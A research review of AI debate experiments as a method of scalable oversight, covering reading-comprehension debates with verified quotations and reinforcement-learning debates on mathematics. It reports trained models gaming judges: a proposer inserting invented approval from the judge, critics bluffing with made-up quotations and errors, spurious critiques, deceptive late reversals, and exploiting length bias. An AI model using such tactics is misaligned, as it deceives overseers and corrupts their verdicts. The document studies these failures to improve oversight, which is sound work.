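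The replication included a very small test of communication in which agents could attach one of two symbols to each cell, and the judge could learn what the symbols meant. The symbols hardly affected accuracy, because the agents mostly used them to repeat a claim the judge already knew. The experimenters suspect that arguments help most when a judge has the evidence but can't work out what follows from it, as when it hears both the heart and stroke figures but doesn't add them up. A picture game can't test this well, because its judge is limited more by missing evidence than by poor reasoning.

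In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels, which is closer to selecting facts. They choose from a list of concepts that another program has detected in the image, so they can't dispute which concepts are present, whereas the two sides in a debate could.

Training the judge was the most successful remedy in these experiments, but it is also the hardest to apply elsewhere because it relied on knowing the true class of every picture. Irving and colleagues had kept their judge frozen for this reason. Developers could train a judge on questions with known answers and hope that the training carries over to harder ones, but none of the picture experiments tested that. The contrast between debate and consultancy is more relevant for a judge that can't be corrected, and a similar contrast appears in text experiments. Arnesen and colleagues found that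 judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but found no such relationship for consultants.

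## Experiments with hidden passages and verified quotations

Most text experiments on debate hide a short story from the judge. The debaters can read the whole story and quote from it, but the judge sees only a question, two possible answers and what the debaters write. One debater argues for the right answer and the other for the wrong one.

The stories usually come from QuALITY, the set of reading questions that Guan and Hou used, and most experimenters pick its hardest questions. Michael and colleagues explain that most readers who had 45 seconds to skim the story got these questions wrong, while every reader with unlimited time got them right. The experimenters keep only the right answer and the wrong answer that readers found most plausible. Many of the stories are old science fiction, so judges have little basis for choosing an answer before the debate starts. In 91% of the debates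 that Michael and colleagues ran, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in each answer.

A debater could make up a line from a story that the judge can't see. To prevent this, a program checks each quotation against the story and marks it as verified if the exact words appear there. When the judge is a language model, the experimenters tell it to trust only verified quotations.

Verified quotations resemble fully normalized arguments because a debater can choose them but can't change their wording. Debaters can write the prose around the quotations in any tone, and it can contain false claims.

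### An accurate quotation that misleads

Suppose that a story contains this invented passage:

> "We leave them there," Mara told the company's agent. She waited until he had gone, then set a course for the moon where the miners were waiting.

The question is whether Mara meant to rescue the miners. Alice has to argue that she didn't, so she writes that Mara gave the order herself and quotes "We leave them there." The program finds these four words in the story and marks them as verified. A judge who reads only Alice's speech will probably conclude that Mara abandoned the miners.

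Bob can correct this by quoting the next sentence, which is 91 characters long. His job is harder if the context is spread across the story. For example, Mara might learn early that the agent is a spy, hide some fuel in a later scene and change course at the end. Bob then has to quote three passages and explain how they fit together. Three quotations of that length come to 273 characters, more than the 250 characters of quotation per turn that Michael and colleagues allowed their debaters. A rule that made Alice quote whole paragraphs would help in the first case but not in the second.

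Real debates contain similar quotations. Arnesen and colleagues print one about why a family is travelling together. One debater argues that the family wants to make money, and quotes the grandfather boasting about a fortune he has made. The opponent replies that the boast is a personal grievance and is not evidence of the family's plans. In the next speech, the first debater quotes the grandfather grumbling about the quality of their vehicle as further evidence that the trip is a business venture. The judge can see that the grandfather said these things but has to rely on the debaters to know what he was talking about.

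### The first human debates

The earliest of these experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a text to write one convincing explanation for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Other people, who had not read the whole text, then read both explanations and chose an answer, but the explanations did not make them more accurate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges still did about as well without the arguments as with them.

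Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons. Those judges could skim the text themselves for 90 seconds, and may have learned more from that than from the arguments. They also couldn't ask the debaters questions. And because a debater faced at most one rebuttal, making a claim that longer questioning would discredit was less risky.

In their own experiment, Michael and colleagues hid the text completely, let judges ask questions, and let each debate continue until the judge chose to stop. They made these changes together, so we can't tell from the results which mattered most. Their 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, and a consultant could write and quote twice as much.

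The judge's score was log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the judge's final probability for the right answer and t is the number of extra rounds the judge requested. A judge who stops immediately at 50% scores −1. A judge who takes two extra rounds and ends up 90% confident scores about −0.25 if that confidence is in the right answer and about −3.4 if it is in the wrong one. The rule rewards judges for stating their real confidence and for stopping when another round would teach them little.

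Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The average score in consultancies was −1.24, so those judges would have scored better on average by answering 50% at the start and ending the consultancy there.

This result is especially relevant to selection because consultancy judges read about two thirds more of the genuine text than debate judges and still made more mistakes. Consultants quoted about 400 new characters per round, while the two debaters together quoted about 360. Over a whole session, judges saw 5.8% of the story in a consultancy and 3.5% in a debate. Dishonest consultants won 40% of the time, even though the judge could tell that every quotation was real. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants quote more because nothing else they write is credible, whereas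 a debater's claim gains credibility when the opponent can't refute it.

The same experiment also used GPT-4 as a debater and as a consultant, but the opponent made no clear difference. Human judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was poor at finding evidence, and 35% of what it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for human debaters. It was also easy to catch when it lied, so an opponent could add little. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one.

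### Language models selected for persuasion

In a 2023 progress update from Anthropic, Ansh Radhakrishnan describes one of the first attempts to train debaters on these stories. Versions of Claude 2 played both debaters and the judge. Each debater wrote a single argument without seeing the other's, and its reward was how strongly the judge preferred its answer. The experimenters also trained the judge on the correct answers. They set no limit on quotation but planned to add one if debaters began quoting most of the story. The amount of quotation stayed roughly constant throughout training.

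The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, even after training on the same questions. The improvement seems to come from training the judge, because each version of the judge faced the same mixture of weaker and stronger debaters. The debaters' skill was not strongly related to the judge's accuracy. The format gave the honest side little chance to correct a misleading quotation, since it had to guess in advance what the other side would quote.

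Khan and colleagues did find such a relationship, without any training. Their debaters argued for three rounds and could respond to each other's earlier arguments. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had a separate model pick the most convincing of several drafts (16 in the main comparison with consultancy). This model couldn't see the story, so it picked drafts that would appeal to someone in the judge's position and couldn't check whether a quotation was fair to its context.

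Khan and colleagues rated 20 debaters on the Elo scale used in chess. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of their debates. The same model earned a higher rating when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. With consultants, by contrast, selecting arguments more heavily helped those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

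The table compares their main results with those from the earlier experiment.

| Experiment | Who argues | Who judges | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 54% | 76% |

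In Khan and colleagues' study, human judges who saw no arguments were right 60% of the time, and the model judge was right 48% of the time. A consultant therefore helped the model judge very little, although every transcript had the same 900-word limit.

Part of the problem was that the model judge agreed too readily. Arnesen and colleagues point out that it sided with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Consultants are right only half the time, so a judge who agrees with 90% of them can't be right more than 60% of the time, even if every consultant it rejects is wrong. This tendency does less damage in a debate, where agreeing with one side means disagreeing with the other. The fall in accuracy for persuasive consultants may therefore reflect the judge's tendency to agree as much as the consultants' choice of evidence. Human judges are probably a fairer test, and adding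 an opponent raised their accuracy by 10 points.

Checking quotations helps only if the judge takes the result into account. The team found that model judges gave credit to unverified quotations despite the warning, and had to rewrite the judge's instructions to correct this.

Debate may owe much of its success in these experiments to the hidden text, because quotations from it give judges facts they could not otherwise get. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared nine kinds of task, with 128 questions each. Three of them hid an article from the judge, and the rest covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat consultancy on every task. When there was a hidden article, judges also did better with a debate than on their own, though not as well as judges who could read the article. On the other tasks, where debaters had no hidden text to quote,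 debate gave the weaker judges little or no advantage over answering alone.

The same experiments included a version in which the AI chose which answer to defend. In consultancy, the judge was just as convinced when the AI chose the wrong answer as when it chose the correct one, so training on those verdicts would reward the AI's mistakes as much as its correct answers. In debate, the judge was a little less likely than in consultancy to accept a correct answer but much less likely to accept a wrong one. Stronger debaters also made judges more accurate, but the effect was smaller than in earlier work, and selecting the best of several arguments made little difference.

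### Training debaters to win

Choosing the best of several drafts can only find arguments the model already writes fairly often, while training can make it write arguments it would hardly ever have produced before. Arnesen and colleagues tested whether the benefits of debate persist under this stronger pressure.

The debater was a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters that could read a whole story at once. The researchers first trained it to imitate 2,574 debate speeches, most of them by GPT-4-Turbo and the rest by people. The judge was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that they trained to predict human judges' verdicts and then froze. Before this training, it agreed with consultants 72% of the time.

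The next stage was self-play. Each debate had two turns, and in each turn both debaters wrote their speeches without seeing the other's. One debater wrote two versions of its first speech. The debate continued separately from each version, and each time the same debater wrote two versions of its second speech, which made four complete debates. Each version of the first speech was scored by averaging the judge's final confidence in this debater over the two debates that followed from it. For example, if the judge's confidence was 70% and 60% in the debates from the first version, and 40% and 30% in those from the second, the two versions would score 65% and 35%.

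The model then learned from these pairs of speeches through a form of direct preference optimization. The usual version of this method ignores how much better one text is than the other. Arnesen and colleagues instead set a target for how strongly the model should prefer a speech with score c₁ to one with score c₂:

1 / (1 + e^(−7(c₁ − c₂)))

The target is 89% for scores of 65% and 35%, and 67% for second speeches that score 70% and 60%. A speech that barely changes the judge's confidence therefore has little influence on training. Training had two stages, each with 7,512 new pairs of speeches. Consultants were trained in the same way, except that the judge scored their speeches without an opposing case.

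The final debater beat its starting version 82.5% of the time. On 433 new questions, the judge was also 4 percentage points more accurate with the final debater than with the starting version, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The debaters' reward had not depended on which answers were correct. Training also made consultants more convincing, with the judge accepting their answer about half the time, up from 36%, but the judge was no more accurate than before.

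To find out why debate helped, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three forms of consultancy. The accuracy figures are averages over all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Speeches for each answer separately, with the two results averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Speeches for both answers side by side | 75% |
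| Debate | Speeches for both answers, after the debaters have seen each other's first speech | 77% |

Most of the improvement from 68% to 77% came from having a case for each answer and reading the two cases together. Letting the debaters respond to each other added at most 2 points. In another experiment, judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could respond to the other. Arnesen and colleagues conclude that either the debaters didn't meaningfully refute each other or the judge didn't benefit when they did.

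The debaters in this experiment were apparently good at presenting evidence for their own answers, but they added little by supplying context that each other's quotations left out. An opponent may therefore protect the judge mainly from omissions of evidence that the opponent would have quoted anyway. In the story about Mara, the sentence about her change of course is Bob's best evidence. He would quote it even if he never saw Alice's speech, and the judge would then have both quotations. But the fact that the agent is a spy matters mainly because it explains why Mara said "We leave them there," so Bob has little reason to mention it until Alice quotes those words.

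Competition still mattered during training. The judge reads one speech for each answer in both a one-turn debate and a double consultancy. Yet in the second half of training, judges were more accurate when reading speeches by models trained to debate than by models trained as consultants, though the difference was not statistically significant for the last consultant. An unsupported claim may be easier to recognize beside a well-supported one, which would give debaters a reason to look for evidence.

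Their use of quotation fits this explanation. By the end of training, debaters quoted 96% more words than at the start. Consultants quoted 70% less, although this figure varied so much that the trend was barely significant. In the consultants' second speeches, 98% of the quoted material had already appeared in their first. The debaters' new habits also worked on GPT-4o, which had no training as a judge. Their win rates with GPT-4o and with the trained judge had a correlation of 0.98. For consultants the correlation was 0.51, so some of what they had learned probably exploited quirks of the trained judge.

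This is the hidden-passage experiment closest to training debaters after style normalization. In preliminary work, the same group found that dishonest debaters could raise an untrained judge's error rate by 10 percentage points just by repeating the question and their answer at the start and end of a speech. Ending a speech with a fake verdict in the judge's own format worked equally well. Neither trick worked after the judge was trained on human verdicts. If the judge in the main experiment was similarly resistant, some tricks of presentation no longer worked while the debaters were learning to win. The debaters turned to quotation, which is a form of selection, and the judge became slightly more accurate.

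That is encouraging but far from a full test, because the debaters still wrote in their own style, the model was small, and the group had tested only two tricks. Counting quoted words also can't show whether the quotations represented the story fairly. In the preliminary work, the group gave GPT-4-Turbo only a debater's quotations and asked which answer they supported. It was right between 59% and 72% of the time, depending on the debater, compared with 50% for guessing. So without the debater's explanation, the quotations were often not enough to identify the right answer.

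The judge also remained unreliable on difficult questions. It was right in 82.5% of debates when the starting model would have chosen the right answer, but in 65.7% when that model would have chosen the wrong one. Accuracy improved with the debaters' skill on both kinds of question, though.

### Letting the judge check a few claims

Quotation checking covers only words that debaters present as quotations. An experiment from April 2026 tested whether judges do better when they also check some of the debaters' own claims against the source, and found that a few checks made judges worse.

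The experimenter used a language model to write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents and 106 questions about them. Two copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, could read the descriptions and debated each question three times, for a total of 318 debates. One judge was another copy of the same model, and the other was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Neither judge could read the descriptions, but both could ask whether the text supported a particular claim by querying a separate model, which answered "yes", "no" or "not addressed". The table shows how often the dishonest debater won.

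| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | – |

With two checks, the larger judge got about 30 debates wrong instead of 6. The experimenter then read the debates that a judge had decided correctly without checks but wrongly with them. About 80% of the smaller judge's mistakes in these debates happened because it checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and took its truth as a sign that the debater was right.

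One question, for example, asks whether a blockade strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's. The right answer is that the blockade strengthened it, because the country developed its own iron industry while the rival lost 60% of its toll income. But the country also lost its supply of tin, and the rival kept control of the mountain passes. A dishonest debater can mention both of these facts, and a judge who checks them will find that they are true. The judge still won't know how much they matter compared with the iron and the tolls, which the verdict depends on, because each check only tests whether one claim is true.

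About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes instead came from the checking model wrongly answering "no" when the honest debater had said something true or nearly true. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text reported the payment but didn't mention whether there was a dispute, so the correct answer was "not addressed". Better checking could prevent such mistakes, and they are weak evidence about persuasion.

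The experiment was also small, with only 106 different questions and only 39 debates that tested the larger judge with 20 checks. The debaters had no training, and the larger judge easily beat the dishonest one. Still, style normalization could not prevent mistakes like the smaller judge's, because the misleading statements were true. A debater in training could learn to include accurate but irrelevant claims because the judge is likely to check them.

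### How often an opponent supplied the missing context

None of these experiments counted how many quotations were misleading or how often the opponent corrected them, but the judges' accuracy gives a rough idea. Michael and colleagues estimate that people who could read the whole story would be right about 92.5% of the time. Judges of human consultants fell 18.5 points short of this, and adding an opponent recovered 10 of those points. The model judge of Khan and colleagues also scored 92.5% when it could read the story. It fell about 38 points short with a consultant, and adding an opponent recovered about 22. In both cases, the opponent restored a little over half of the accuracy lost by not seeing the text. Missing context accounts for only part of the remaining loss, because judges also misunderstood some evidence they did see.

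Michael and colleagues' tally of mistaken verdicts allows a more direct comparison. In 13 of their 96 consultancies, the judge reached the wrong verdict after failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Only about half of the consultants were dishonest, so this happened in roughly a quarter of the cases where it could have. In 11 of the 154 debates (7%), the judge reached the wrong verdict and the honest side had failed to present important evidence. The honest side may also have omitted important evidence in debates that the judge got right.

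The honest debaters in those 11 debates could read the whole story, but they either overlooked the passage they needed or didn't realize that the judge needed to see it. Language models have the same problem. Khan and colleagues examined mistaken verdicts by hand and traced two thirds of them to poor choices of quotation by the debater with the right answer. Better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, which may be one reason judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive.

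In other debates, the opponent supplied the context, but the judge still reached the wrong verdict. Judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest side in 9 of the 24 mistaken verdicts that Michael and colleagues analyzed. In 6 they stopped after the opening statements, before either side could respond to the other, and in another 2 they stopped as soon as they had changed their minds. Requiring one more round would let the honest debater reply in those last cases, with little extra effort.

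The problem is harder when the missing context is too long to quote. Human debaters could settle most of these questions by revealing 3.5% of a story, because a few passages usually contained the answer. Michael and colleagues warn that some knowledge comes from a complicated pattern across many examples, and even an honest expert may not be able to justify it briefly. If Alice quotes the one scene where a character is cruel, Bob may need fifty ordinary scenes to show that the character is usually kind. He can state this in a sentence, but he can't prove it within the limit, and the judge has been told to trust only quotations.

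## Reinforcement learning of debaters under length limits

In the hidden-passage experiments, debaters had facts that the judge couldn't see. In mathematics and programming, the judge can read the whole question and solution, but may not be able to tell whether the solution is right. Debaters have fewer facts to hide, but they can still choose which step to attack and how to describe it. Three experiments from the summer of 2026 studied debates like this. Two used reinforcement learning, and the third selected the best of many responses without training.

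### A critic with 50 to 150 words

Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a debater of the same class as the company's Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics. Alice, the proposer, writes a solution, and Bob, the critic, writes a critique of it. A frozen judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times on each debate, and the debaters share the reward in proportion to the votes each receives.

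Both debaters can reason privately before they write. About half of each training batch trains the model to write better solutions, and the other half trains it to write better critiques. The judge solves about 67% of the problems on its own. Before training, the debater solves slightly fewer, but it soon overtakes the judge.

Bob had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt stated the limit, and Bob lost reward in proportion to any excess. Alice's solution had no word limit. The team didn't restrict tone or formatting, although it instructed the judge to ignore persuasive language.

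For comparison, the team also trained Alice with the judge but no critic, and with the true answers as the reward. The table shows the proposer's peak accuracy on problems kept out of training.

| Source of the reward | Peak proposer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised peak accuracy by 2.1 points, about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. These figures come from four runs with a critic, three without one and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% chance that debate really has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

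The paper puts more weight on what happened after accuracy peaked. Without a critic, the judge kept giving Alice higher rewards as her answers got worse, and the correlation between its verdicts and the truth steadily weakened. With a critic, that correlation lasted much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak. This matters because developers who don't have the true answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

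Slower training may account for some of this stability. In the debate runs, the team cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train solutions, so Alice had less chance to learn to exploit the judge. The team also matched each debater against slightly earlier and later versions of its opponent. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, so the later part of the runs may not show what a critic would learn under stronger training pressure.

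### What the proposer learned when nobody could reply

Without a critic, Alice learned to include made-up approval of her own work in her solutions, written as if it came from the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained this 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%.

In one problem, a boss adds nine letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the question is how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. Alice assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch and answers 128. The correct answer is 704, because letter 9 could arrive later in the afternoon or could already be finished. She then adds notes in which "Bob" checks every step and finds no flaws, and "the judge" calls the logic clean. The real judge repeats her argument and accepts the answer.

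This trick is harder to use when the real Bob speaks next, and Alice did not use it in the later stages of debate training. She still took mathematical shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Without a critic, the judge became less careful as training went on, and its written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. In the debates, the judge continued to work through the solution and the critique step by step.

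### What the critic learned within the limit

Bob learned two main strategies. One was to point out steps that Alice had skipped or claims she hadn't justified, which the judge found convincing. The other was to quibble about the wording of the problem, such as whether its numbers could be complex. Quibbles sometimes won a few of the eight votes but rarely a majority. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely by the end.

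A short critique could be very effective. In one debate with a 100-word limit, Alice had to find the smallest product of two sums that add up to 8. She worked out that one of the sums must be at least about 3.62, and calculated the product at that value. Bob replied that that sum can never equal 3.62, because an equation that needs three positive solutions would then have only one. The judge checked this and ruled against Alice. Style normalization would rightly leave this critique almost unchanged.

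In another debate, Alice correctly found the two values of x that make three expressions a geometric sequence. To be thorough, she also checked the case where the first expression is zero. Bob claimed that this check contradicted the rest of her solution. The judge worked through the algebra and rejected his claim.

Bob ended up behaving the same way under two different prompts, because he was rewarded only for votes against Alice. In most runs, the prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and criticizes only errors that change the answer. In another run, it told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. This suggests that telling debaters to write neutrally would be an unreliable form of style normalization, because training could override that instruction too if emphatic prose won more votes.

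Bob learned to write emphatically. With a limit of 150 words, he used more bold type and forceful language than with shorter limits, and he sometimes won most of the debates, although Alice's accuracy remained stable. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues describe critiques, written in capitals, in which Bob insisted that the judge must rule against Alice because of a "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

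### Bluffs and invented quotations

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The judge was now unlikely to solve the problems itself and had to rely more on the debate.

Against this judge, Bob mostly bluffed. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Nearly all his valid critiques were about her copying mistakes. The judge often accepted the bluffs, even though it could have checked them against the question and Alice's solution.

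With the weakened judge, giving Alice a rebuttal made the verdicts more reliable and raised her accuracy nearly to its level with the standard judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary runs with the standard judge showed no benefit from a rebuttal. Alice also learned to use bold type, capitals and accusations against Bob in her rebuttals.

One of Bob's bluffs contained no definite falsehood. Alice had solved an equation correctly, and Bob asked the judge to look carefully at how she had calculated a derivative and what she had concluded from it. He didn't say that either was wrong. One version of his prompt had suggested this tactic for when he couldn't find an error. Pointing to a correct step can make a judge doubt it, but it can also be honest advice about where to look. Alice defended the step in her rebuttal, and the judge ruled for her.

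The team also prompted the critic, Bob, to bring about the wrong verdict by defending Alice when she was wrong and attacking her when she was right. With the weakened judge, Bob kept inventing arithmetic errors throughout training. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as with the ordinary critic. A proposer can therefore benefit from debate training even when the critic is dishonest.

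For this reason, Kenton and colleagues don't require Bob to be truthful. They plan to keep only Alice's first response after training and discard the rest of the debate. They compare Bob to a defense attorney, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But this argument wouldn't justify letting Bob be untruthful if someone planned to rely on the judge's verdicts as well as Alice's answers.

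### Why the limit was needed and what it costs

In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, while Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias towards longer text. They warn that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless the rules restrict the debaters.

The limit worked by removing the reward for one way of winning, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. But it may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle mistake. With 100 words, he can name the step that fails but may not have room to show why, and the judge may then side with Alice. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a drawback, and want protocols that allow longer explanations without letting the critic exploit the judge.

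The team found little sign that shorter limits reduced accuracy. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words had similar peak accuracy. Competition mathematics may suit short critiques, because one false step is often enough to make an answer wrong. A 50-word limit would probably reduce accuracy more on questions that depend on weighing many pieces of evidence. The team didn't report any limits above 150 words, so the length at which the critic starts to dominate is unknown.

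The length of the critiques was probably not the only limit on accuracy. In a separate test, the team trained Bob with the true answers. He learned to classify Alice's solutions as right or wrong when they rewarded him for that, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. They suggest that the judge's votes were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge changed its verdict too rarely.

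### Fixing the format of the solution

Another of the team's experiments, which had no critic, came closer to style normalization. They told Alice to write her solution as numbered steps, each with a limited number of characters, and reduced her reward if she broke the format. The idea was that a judge could check small steps more easily than a long solution.

This did worse than training with no critic and no fixed format. Alice's accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell faster. The team suspects that following the format left Alice less capacity for mathematical reasoning, but they didn't examine the solutions closely enough to learn how Alice misled the judge.

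The result counts against a simple version of the removal hypothesis, because Alice still learned to win without being right when the judge read solutions in a standard layout. However, she had to produce that layout herself. A separate rewriter would let her write in whatever way helped her solve the problem. The format also didn't restrict her tone or most of her wording, so she may have used other kinds of style.

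Showing the judge two of Alice's solutions and asking which was better didn't help either. Alice learned to exploit the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time, because the judge chose between the two for reasons other than correctness.

### Critics that agreed and then reversed

The results of a July 2026 experiment were less reassuring about the judge. The experimenters trained debaters on the harder questions in MATH, a standard set of competition problems. The debaters were versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the main judge was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each piece of writing could contain up to 768 tokens, or roughly 550 words, compared with Bob's limit of 50 to 150 words.

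In the shorter version, the proposer wrote a solution and the critic replied. The longer version added a rebuttal from the proposer and a final reply from the critic. The critics learned to attack every solution, whether or not it was correct. They used strong emotional language and repeatedly called solutions incomplete or inadequate as proofs. The experimenters call these attacks spurious critiques.

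In the longer version, critics also learned to concede deceptively. They first agreed that the solution appeared correct, then declared it wrong in their final turn. The early agreement gave the proposer nothing to rebut, and the order of turns left the proposer no chance to answer the final attack. The experimenters suggest having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, or penalizing a critic when the proposer can show that a critique is spurious.

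After about 50 training steps of the longer version, the smaller judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mostly because it rejected more correct solutions. A judge as capable as the debaters declined in the same way, but more slowly. Yet the proposer's accuracy kept rising in both cases.

The training method helps explain how this is possible. As in GRPO, the experimenters compared each proposer's reward with the average over eight debates on the same problem. A correct solution therefore only has to win more often than a wrong one, even if it doesn't win often. The table illustrates this with invented numbers.

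| | Before the critic learns to hack the judge | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 90% | 30% |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 50% | 5% |
| Advantage of a correct solution | 40 points | 25 points |
| Judge accuracy if 80% of solutions are correct | 82% | 43% |

The judge's accuracy falls by almost half, but correct solutions keep a clear advantage, so training still favors them. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, that advantage would disappear and the proposer would have nothing to learn from.

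With the smaller judge, debate produced a proposer that was more accurate than one trained without a critic but less accurate than one trained on the true answers. With the stronger judge, all the methods did about equally well, probably because that judge could already recognize nearly all correct solutions. The experimenters ran each method only once, and they had put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for training without a critic.

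It isn't clear why the judge held up in one experiment and not in the other. Kenton and colleagues note that the July debaters had nearly mastered their easier problems before training, and think this is why the other team restricted the debaters' private reasoning. The July critics also had more room for rhetoric and faced a smaller judge. Bob's bluffs against the weakened Gemini judge suggest that the judge's ability was important, but nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

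### Choosing the best of many critiques

These experiments don't show whether the critic has to learn at all. Researchers at Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies debate, tested this with best-of-N sampling, which let them adjust the optimization pressure on each debater separately.

The experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, as the main judge. Each question had 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 pieces of text, at a cost of around $500. The judge answered "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct, and the score was its probability of answering "yes".

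They then calculated what a debater would do if it drew n of its N responses at random, with repeats allowed, and used the one with the best score. If r is a response's rank from the bottom, the chance of choosing it is:

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions, the highest-scoring one has a 2% chance of being selected when n is 1, 18% when n is 10, and 33% when n is 20. The critic chooses the same way but favors critiques that lower the proposer's score. The proposer selects using its average score after the critic has chosen.

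The main experiment had only 28 questions. Ten were programming problems, and the others were visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1 and mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. Sonnet answered each one correctly in 5% to 60% of attempts.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made the proposer win more often but give fewer correct answers. Adding a critic prevented this fall, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. On the puzzles, selection without a critic improved accuracy by about 20 points, and the extra turns improved it further. On the proofs, a critic helped but a rebuttal lowered accuracy. Giving the proposer more room to think, to match the length of the debates, worked less well than debate on the programming problems and puzzles but better on the proofs.

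Choosing the strongest critiques instead of typical ones made almost no difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. The experiment gives no clear evidence that the critic needs optimization, though it was too noisy to detect small benefits.

This seems to conflict with a preliminary result from Kenton and colleagues, in which separate critic models that didn't learn did no better than having no critic. Two differences may explain the conflict. First, the best-of-N experiment averaged each solution's score over all 50 critiques to represent a typical critic. A short follow-up analysis found that most of the benefit came from this averaging, which is usually impractical in training. Second, best-of-N treats each question separately, so it can't show what happens when a proposer learns a trick on one question and uses it on the next. Kenton and colleagues found that success in convincing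 the judge carried over to new problems more easily than success in solving them. They suggest this may be because the judge makes the same errors on many problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If the critic never learns, the proposer can exploit it as well as the fixed judge.

The best-of-N critiques also show what the judge rewards. One incorrect program was supposed to calculate the average time a random walk takes to visit every point of a network. In a weak critique, the critic tried several small cases and reported that the program's formula kept matching by accident, which left the proposer with a 59% chance of winning. In a stronger critique, the critic tried a starting point with two neighbors, claimed that the right answer was 4, and showed that the formula gives 6, which reduced the proposer's chance of winning to zero.

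The right answer is 5, because the first step reaches one neighbor and reaching the other takes four more steps on average. The critic had found an input on which the program fails, but its own calculation was also wrong. It still persuaded the judge by giving a specific number. This led to the right verdict here, but an equally specific wrong number could lead the judge to reject a correct program.

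On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critics improved accuracy because they were better at computing counterexamples. On another problem, even the strongest critic couldn't find a working counterexample, and selecting for persuasive critiques made accuracy worse.

### Which tactics would survive

These experiments restricted length at most and did not control tone, so they only partly test style normalization. The table sorts the debaters' tactics by whether they would probably be removed by paraphrasing each speech neutrally or by checking quotations against the opponent's text. None of the three experiments tried either remedy.

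| Tactic | Would a neutral paraphrase remove it? | Would a quotation check remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bold type and capitals | Yes | No |
| Emotive or accusing language | Mostly | No |
| Invented quotations from the opponent | No | Yes |
| False claims that the opponent misread the question | No | No |
| Invented errors in arithmetic | No | No |
| Quibbles about the wording of the problem | No | No |
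| Calling a correct solution incomplete | No | No |
| Drawing suspicion to a correct step | No | No |
| Agreeing first and reversing in the last turn | No | No |
| Invented approval from the judge or critic | Probably not | Only if written as a quotation |

A paraphrase would still help. The July experimenters thought the smaller judge couldn't resist strong emotional language, so a calm version of the same critique might have won fewer votes. But a rewriter that turns "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw" into "a flaw" keeps the claim that Alice's solution has a flaw, which is still false if the solution is correct.

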